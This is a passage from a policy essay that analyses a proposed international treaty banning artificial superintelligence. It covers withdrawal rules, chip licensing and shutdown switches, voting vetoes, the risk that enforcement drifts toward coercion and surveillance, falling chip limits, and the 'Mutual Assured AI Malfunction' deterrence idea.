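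If the chips needed a new licence every 30 days, they would stop working within about a month of the last renewal. A state that needed eight months to build ASI would lose its computing power long before it finished.

Suppose five countries each hold a key for approving chip licences. If a licence needs all five keys, any one country can shut down everyone's chips, perhaps to gain an advantage in a trade dispute. If it needs only three, no single country can do that, but a departing state with two loyal allies can keep its chips running.

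No reliable version of the locks exists yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls able to resist secret tampering by a capable state, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after it. The licensing scheme would also cover only new chips, so the old ones would have to wear out or go into storage first. A country with its own chip factories might secretly make chips without locks.

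Keeping a country's chips in foreign data centres would require no new technology. The arrangement resembles the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, except that the potential defector's equipment would be in another country instead of its own. A great power could send troops to recover its chips, but an invasion is slow to prepare and hard to hide, and the host could wreck the chips before the troops arrived.

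Siting the chips abroad also changes who has to use force first. Under Article XV, if a state keeps its chips and uses them, the other members must decide whether to attack it. If the chips are abroad, the departing state has to attack to get them back. The host could then claim ordinary self-defence, which would be far easier to justify than bombing a data centre because of what it might produce.

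### Whether this is really a right to leave

The main objection to conditional withdrawal is that it amounts to a ban on leaving. A state normally leaves a treaty to regain the freedom to do what the treaty prohibits. Under the MIRI draft, a state that left could never use that freedom, because others might bomb it if it tried to build ASI. It would even lose the right, which members keep, to run large data centres under inspection. Scher and colleagues confirm that the parties would regard a state that leaves as having given up its right to AI infrastructure.

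For a state that wants to build ASI, this objection is correct, and its position is the same as under a no-exit treaty.

But states also leave treaties for other reasons. A government might resent foreign inspectors, object to American and Chinese control of the Council or want to stop supervising its own researchers. It could leave, rent AI services from abroad and do without large data centres of its own. A no-exit treaty would require it to admit inspectors indefinitely, whereas the MIRI draft would let it withdraw once it no longer had the hardware to pose a threat.

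Supporters can also reply that conditional withdrawal replaces an open-ended threat with a known procedure. When North Korea left the NPT, no agreed list set out what it had to surrender to avoid a confrontation, or when other governments could stop worrying. Under Article XV, the departing state knows what it has to do, and the other members can count chips instead of arguing about its intentions. Scher and colleagues say the procedure is meant to reduce the need for Protective Actions.

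That reply is persuasive about how often force would be needed, but it does not show that a ban could work without force. A government may surrender its chips only because it expects to be attacked if it refuses. Premise 4 therefore still holds for a state determined to build ASI, unless the members have arranged the hardware in advance so that a state loses the means to build ASI by leaving. Expiring licences and data centres in other countries are the best candidates for a third option besides a leaky ban and a coercive one.

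### If the departing state refuses to dismantle

A state that has given notice of withdrawal is still a party during the notice period, so refusing to give up its chips is a breach. The Council can demand the hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, and other members can stop selling chips to the state.

An early refusal would be a useful warning, but the draft sets no timetable within the twelve months, so a state could keep all its chips until the last few weeks and claim that it was still preparing. The table shows why a timetable matters by comparing a state that removes its chips at a steady rate with one that has removed none. Each row gives the time the state would need to build ASI if it expelled the inspectors in that month and started building. The table reuses the invented figure of eight months with a full stock of chips and assumes that the work takes twice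 as long with half the chips.

| Months after notice | Chips left after steady removal | Time to ASI after steady removal | Time to ASI if it has removed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 10.7 months | 8 months |
| 6 | 50% | 16 months | 8 months |
| 9 | 25% | 32 months | 8 months |
| 11 | 8% | 96 months | 8 months |

A monthly schedule would therefore be a simple improvement. A state that missed its first target would reveal its intentions with eleven months of notice left, and one that changed its mind halfway through would already have doubled the time it needed.

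The draft is also unclear about what happens if the state still has the chips when the twelve months end. The state may have left anyway and remain responsible for its breach, or it may still be a party until it has dismantled everything. The League of Nations took the second, stricter approach. Drafters of an AI ban could do the same by stating that a withdrawal takes effect only when the technical body certifies that the hardware is gone.

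Other members could refuse to certify a state that had met every condition, which would make the agreement a no-exit treaty in practice. An independent panel with a deadline for its decision would reduce this risk.

Article XII allows Protective Actions against work aimed at ASI. It also might not cover a state that withdraws and keeps its chips but uses them only to run existing models, although that state could start a banned training run at any time. Some members would want to strike before it did, while others would object to attacking a country that had built nothing. Drafters could settle the question by allowing Protective Actions against any state that keeps a large cluster after withdrawing. That rule would be clearer, but it would let members bomb a state that had no plan to build ASI.

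### If the departing state is the United States or China

The procedure is weakest against the two countries that matter most. The draft does not suspend either country's veto on the Executive Council during its twelve months' notice, so a withdrawing country could block sanctions, overrule the technical body, and prevent a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its own territory.

The veto would not legally protect a withdrawing country from attack. Under Article XII, any party can take a Protective Action alone, and the Council reviews it only afterwards. If the United States were leaving, China could bomb an American data centre without the Council's approval. China could probably then block a finding that the strike was unjustified, since the Council acts by consensus. The review would therefore do little to restrain either country.

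Under the majority voting in the If Anyone Builds It draft, the other members could outvote a departing great power. A treaty could instead keep the vetoes but bar a departing state from voting on its own case. The UN Charter similarly bars a Security Council member from voting on the peaceful settlement of a dispute it is involved in, but members have seldom followed this rule.

Better voting rules would not make a nuclear-armed state dismantle its chips. Of the measures discussed here, mutual shutdown switches might be the only one that could stop either country's project without bombing or invasion.

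Each government would have good reason to hesitate before accepting these switches. A switch powerful enough to stop an ASI project would also stop every hospital, bank and government office that relied on the same chips. In a crisis over Taiwan, each side might fear that the other would use its switch first. Limiting the switches to the largest data centres would reduce the damage but leave more computing power beyond their reach. The two governments would also have to install the switches while both still wanted the ban, because one already considering withdrawal could delay the work.

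## Whether the dilemma pushes a ban's enforcers toward more coercion

Claim 5 is that a ban's enforcement becomes harsher, reaches more people or begins earlier than the members first agreed. The argument is that enforcers who worry that a state will leave and build ASI before they can respond have reason to act sooner, against more states and against smaller facilities.

A change counts as drift only if it goes beyond the original agreement. MIRI's draft allows military strikes from the day it takes effect, so a strike under its rules would be coercive but not drift. Bombing a state for owning a small cluster that the draft permits would be drift.

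### Acting earlier, against preparations

When breakout time shrinks, enforcers have to act sooner. In the earlier illustration, members needed three months to notice a secret project, six to agree on a response and one to carry out an air strike. If breakout time fell from eight months to four, they would be slightly too late even with a response agreed in advance. They would also have to notice the project sooner, when the evidence would mostly be of preparations, such as chip purchases, recruitment of researchers or a refused inspection.

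Acting on evidence of preparations produces more false alarms than waiting for training to start. Suppose intelligence agencies examine 200 suspicious build-ups, of which ten are real ASI projects. If they wait until training starts, they might correctly identify nine of the ten and wrongly accuse 1% of the other 190, or about two, so about one accusation in six would be wrong. If they act on preparations, they might also identify nine but wrongly accuse 10% of the others, or 19, so about two accusations in three would be wrong. The accused governments would not accept that error rate, though a government that fears extinction might.

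Earlier action can also be milder. Members that notice a build-up early can stop selling chips to the state, but if they notice it late, air strikes may be the only option left. The worst combination is acting early and harshly, which becomes likely if the enforcers think breakout takes weeks.

### Reaching states outside the ban

A ban makes outsiders more dangerous to its members, because the members have stopped developing AI and the outsiders have not. A MIRI post of November 2025 warns that if only some countries join, the cautious ones slow down while the reckless ones race ahead, which requires "ever more invasive and destabilizing countermeasures". Members also have to watch each outsider, and the cost discourages small countries from joining. A few researchers who move abroad could greatly help an outsider's project.

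Under the post's proposal, members would refuse to import AI services from outsiders and restrict outsiders' supply of chips and raw materials before resorting to Protective Actions. Researchers who moved to a non-party to escape the rules would risk arrest. The earlier treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It would also require every party to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against ASI development in non-party states. A small member that disliked another member's sabotage campaign would therefore have promised not to impede it.

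Most of this would be part of the original agreement, so it would not be drift for the members, but outsiders would never have agreed to any of it. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition, in which former rivals unite against an urgent common threat. The members may see themselves that way, but a country outside the coalition that expected AI to be safe would see an alliance claiming authority over its research.

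Eva B describes a draft agreement in which middle powers would press countries outside it, even superpowers, into a ban by using export controls on AI hardware and software and import restrictions on AI services. The plan relies on trade because its members could not realistically bomb the United States or China.

### How far the chip limit might fall

The limit on unmonitored hardware is the clearest example of how enforcement could spread. MIRI's draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably are too, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They already suggest that the limit might have to drop to eight.

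The limit exists to restrict what an unmonitored cluster can achieve in a given time. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the limit must fall after t years to

N(t) = 16 / g^t

chips. Scher and colleagues assume that the requirement falls threefold a year if nothing interrupts the trend. If the research limits failed completely, the chip limit would have to fall to 16/3, or about 5, after one year. It would be 16/9, or about 2, after two years and 16/27, or about 0.6, after three. It would pass one chip after ln 16 / ln 3 years, or about two and a half.

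By then the rules would reach small companies, university laboratories and a few wealthy hobbyists. After four years the limit would be about 0.2 chips, roughly as fast as the best gaming graphics card sold in 2025. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so would not be morally desirable.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) supports the threefold figure, listing three sources that put the yearly improvement at about three or four times. Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold improvement in recent models but forecasts about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

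| Yearly fall in computation needed | Limit after 1 year | Limit after 2 years | Limit after 3 years | Time until the limit is one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 years |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 1.2 years |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 11 months |

The higher estimates probably exaggerate the danger to a ban. The MIRI post measures how quickly developers catch up with an ability that somebody has already reached, which they can do partly by copying. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger language model's abilities and took about 3% of the computation to train. Under a ban, a small developer could copy the old frontier models in this way, but copying alone would not take it past them towards ASI. The post's estimates also range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold depending on the level of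 ability, which a critic in the discussion took as a sign that the method is unreliable.

Improvements in method may also depend on large computers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. Much of the benefit appears only at scale, so small clusters gain less than the average figures suggest. Researchers also struggle to recognise such methods in small experiments, so a cap on training would slow their discovery. Both effects would help a ban, although the experiments were tiny and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times as large.

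However, researchers restricted to small clusters would have a strong reason to find methods that work well on them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long shortage of computing power could produce algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that developers with small budgets catch up in the long run unless progress shared across the field falls to zero. A leaky research ban would therefore delay the problem. If it halved the pace, so that the requirement fell to a third every two years, the limit would reach one chip after five years instead of two and a half.

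The members might not have to lower the limit at once, because the draft sets its thresholds below the level that its authors consider dangerous. Suppose that building ASI would take 10^27 operations when the ban began, a thousand times the draft's hard limit. If the number of operations needed then fell threefold each year, it would reach the limit in a little over six years. But nobody knows how large the margin is, so cautious enforcers would probably lower the limit early.

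### Who can tighten the rules, and who can object

Under the draft, the head of the technical body can immediately change the training thresholds, the chip limit or the boundaries of banned research if waiting would be a security risk. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Article XIV also lets the Council amend the agreement by consensus of its members, initially the United States and China. Other parties may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote.

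Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The UN Charter does provide otherwise, which is partly why the delegates in San Francisco declined to rule out withdrawal. They saw the freedom to leave as a protection for states that could be outvoted.

The economist Albert Hirschman explained why this protection matters in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation can leave or complain, and managers take complaints more seriously from members who could leave. He added that very easy exit can weaken protest, because the members who care most leave first.

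A simple inequality shows what happens when leaving becomes expensive. Let V be the value of membership to a state, b the burden of the rules and L the cost of leaving. If life outside the treaty is otherwise worth 0, the state stays as long as V − b ≥ −L, which means that the Council can raise the burden as far as

b = V + L.

Suppose membership is worth 10 to a state. If the state can leave without losing anything, the Council can impose a burden of up to 10 before the state would rather leave. If the state must dismantle hardware worth 50 to leave, the Council can impose a burden of up to 60. The dismantling requirement makes withdrawal safer for the other members, but it also removes most of the state's protection against them.

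This loss would affect some countries more than others. A country with no data centres would give up little by leaving, so it could still leave in protest. The United States and China would have to give up a great deal, but they can veto any change they dislike. Countries such as South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would be the most exposed, because they have valuable chip industries and might have no seat on the Council.

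Even these countries would keep some influence. The enforcers need their help to track chips and equipment, and every departure adds another outsider to watch, so the enforcers would find it hard to ignore several countries threatening to leave together. A member that found leaving too damaging could also delay inspections or enforce the rules half-heartedly. That might moderate the Council, but it would also weaken the ban.

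The consensus rule limits hasty tightening, since either the United States or China can refuse to extend an emergency change. Scher and colleagues value the rule because it resists short-term pressure to relax the limits. Both countries must therefore agree before a restriction becomes lasting, but afterwards either one can keep it in force, even if every other party wants it gone. Drafters could reduce this lock-in by giving each new restriction an expiry date or by letting the other parties vote down amendments, but either change would slow reactions to new methods.

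### Why a ban might decay instead

Several constraints work against a drift toward more coercion. The enforcers cannot safely coerce the United States or China, and those two countries would also have to apply any new rule at home. With a chip limit of five, American inspectors would have to enter American universities and start-ups. The members of the Council cover the draft's running costs, so the two governments would also pay for the extra inspectors. The draft requires the Council's consent for surprise inspections, which it calls challenge inspections, and limits them to 20 a year in any one country. That is enough to check a few suspicious data centres, but far too few for thousands of small clusters.

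Members may enforce less if the task becomes larger and more expensive. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Why a research ban?* accepts that if consumer hardware became sufficient for powerful AI, the measures against superintelligence would have to be onerous and "would fail more quickly". The same technical change could therefore make enforcement more coercive and the ban less durable. Members that doubt they can stop an outsider's project may also leave and join the race, as MIRI's post on non-parties warns.

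Enforcement may also weaken inside a country that officially supports the ban. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that Chinese regulators are not independent, so they would struggle to enforce limits on AI against powerful state bodies and the businesses those bodies support. A foreign government might see only paperwork showing compliance. Enforcement could also weaken in the United States, where regulators face lobbying and changes of president.

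Enforcement of nuclear non-proliferation has become more coercive in some cases and weaker in others. Inspectors at first focused on material that states declared. After they missed Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA's board approved a stronger agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors access to more sites, but each state chooses whether to accept it. Countries have used force against Iran more often, beginning with a cyberattack on its centrifuges, reportedly by the United States and Israel, while enforcement of sanctions on North Korea has weakened.

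These two cases suggest that enforcement can become stricter against a state that others can attack at acceptable risk and weaken against one that is too dangerous to attack, though two countries are not enough to establish a rule. An AI ban could easily develop the same way, with small states facing the strictest enforcement even though large ones are more likely to build ASI.

### From force against states to control of citizens

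Bombing a data centre does not give the attacker power over the people who live near it. Israel has bombed Iranian nuclear sites without governing any Iranians, and MIRI's draft treaty rules out regime change and annexation. A ban could therefore involve violence between states while intruding very little on private life. If every government willingly watched its own citizens, a ban could also be very intrusive without any such violence.

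Several more things would have to happen before enforcement against states became general control of citizens. Dangerous training would have to become possible on equipment that many people own. Governments would have to decide that sales records and tip-offs were no longer enough, and give themselves powers to monitor ordinary computers. Other members would have to insist that each government use those powers. Finally, courts and voters would have to fail to confine the powers to AI, or to end them when the danger passed. Better algorithms could cause the first change without anyone choosing it, but the others are political decisions that people can oppose.

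Some of this control over researchers begins on the first day. The draft requires each country to penalise banned research. Inspectors may interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity. They hope the rules can stay narrow because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. But they estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If a dangerous project needed less computing power, the authorities would want to watch more of these people.

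The draft would also offer researchers some protection. Their home government could observe the interviews, and people who reported violations could receive asylum abroad. These rules guard mainly against misconduct by foreign inspectors and retaliation against informants, so they would not help a scientist whose own government labelled inconvenient research dangerous.

### The argument that a lasting ban needs a world state

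Critics of a long pause argue that it would make these political decisions unavoidable. In a 2023 essay on an indefinite pause, Matthew Barnett compares AI to tax havens, which survive because a country that undercuts other countries' taxes gains so much from attracting capital. He argues that a country that broke an AI pause might gain far more, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined. He concludes that a long pause would probably need a world government, and that creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join.

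His case for domestic surveillance rests on falling costs. From an estimate of the human brain's computation, he suggests that about 10^24 operations should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. MIRI's draft bans training above that level, which he put at a cost of around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has historically halved every two or three years, so even if a ban made hardware ten times as expensive, a little over three halvings would cancel the increase within a decade. Better algorithms would lower the cost further, and stopping people from discovering them would require policing what most countries treat as free speech. He thinks maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state, though he calls this uncertain.

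In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose also counts permanent global tyranny as an existential risk, and argues that enforcing a worldwide pause would raise that risk unacceptably. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) calls an earlier MIRI paper on halting AI an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". The MIRI paper proposed chip tracking, centralised data centres and hardware shutdown switches, powers that the 2025 paper says would invite corruption and abuse.

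Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse centralised data centres, monitored training and lists of researchers, but argue that continuing without a ban is more dangerous. A private company would probably build ASI with little public oversight, which would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. A ban would give societies time to prepare institutions that could govern ASI. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest narrow legal limits, transparency and control by several countries for any new powers.

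This reply is strong against anyone who expects ASI to arrive soon and its makers to control it. It is weaker if ASI is decades away, because the surveillance would begin now and the concentration of power would come much later. It also compares having no ban with a ban that works. If the ban failed after twenty years, whoever built ASI might also inherit a ready-made system for tracking chips and researchers.

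Matthew Barnett's argument also doesn't show that world government is needed. He assumes that costs will keep falling as chips and algorithms improve, but MIRI's draft restricts research on both. If the restrictions worked, 10^24 operations would stay expensive and governments could ignore home computers. The dispute therefore depends on whether governments can suppress a field of research for decades by watching a few thousand specialists. Nuclear secrecy is a somewhat encouraging precedent, but bomb designers also needed rare materials, whereas someone with an idea for a better algorithm can test it on a laptop. The critics seem more likely to be right about a ban lasting fifty years than about one lasting ten.

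### Sabotage without a treaty

The coercion in a ban looks different if rivals would attack each other's AI projects even without one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that they would, because one state's superintelligence would endanger the others whether or not it stayed under control. The others therefore have reason to sabotage the project first, with anything from a quiet cyberattack on a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says that it already describes relations between the AI powers.

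Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the standoff safer by telling each other how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside. The draft treaty's rules on Protective Actions serve a similar purpose. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a ban would subject existing threats to rules and might reduce the amount of force used.

The nuclear comparison has weaknesses. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim can retaliate afterwards with its surviving missiles, whereas an AI project gives no such clear signal and sabotage is useless once the project has succeeded. MIRI's 2025 post *Refining MAIM* discusses changes the framework would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining thresholds for escalation and watching rival projects among the problems with no neat technical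 solution. A threatened state could also hide or disperse its chips, and a nuclear-armed one might retaliate if struck.

These doubts affect how much coercion a ban would add. If rivals would not dare to sabotage each other, a world without a treaty would involve less force than Hendrycks and colleagues predict, so most of a ban's coercion would be new. But that world would also have an unrestrained AI race. If rivals would dare to sabotage each other, they might attack without any agreed limits.

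A standoff would probably intrude less on private citizens than a ban would. States in a standoff threaten large projects that aim at dominance, so nobody would need to inspect a five-chip cluster to maintain the standoff. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced chips, but mainly to keep them from terrorists and hostile small states. A ban would restrict many more activities, possibly for decades, and give enforcers more occasions to intervene.

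### Signs of hardening, decay and stability

Outsiders could tell which way a ban was moving from public records and its members' conduct.

| What to watch | Hardening | Decay | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on unmonitored chips | Falls faster than tests of small models justify | Stays the same while members ignore larger clusters | Changes only when published tests support it |
| Thirty-day emergency changes | The Council makes nearly all of them permanent | The Council lets them lapse despite good evidence | The Council extends some and explains why |
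| Reasons given for Protective Actions | Shift from training runs to purchases, hiring or political speeches | Members take no action even against open violations | Stay tied to prohibited work |
| People facing penalties | Grow to include hobbyists and scientists in other fields | Include nobody with powerful friends | Remain those who broke a clear rule |
| Members' response to new burdens | They object but cannot afford to leave | They leave or turn inspectors away | They win changes or accept the reasons |

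A single sign can mislead. A lower chip limit, for example, may be a reasonable response to a real breakthrough. It counts as hardening only if the evidence for a breakthrough is poor or the limit stays low after the danger has passed. Different members may also show different signs at the same time, as Iran and North Korea did under the nuclear treaty.

Stability and decay are especially easy to confuse, because a year with no reported violations could mean that everyone complied or that nobody looked. Random inspections would help tell them apart. If inspectors visited 100 randomly chosen sites and found no hidden cluster, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all such sites had one. The draft allows surprise inspections only where there is credible information about dangerous work. Even if it allowed random ones, 100 visits in any one country would take five years under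 its cap of 20 a year.
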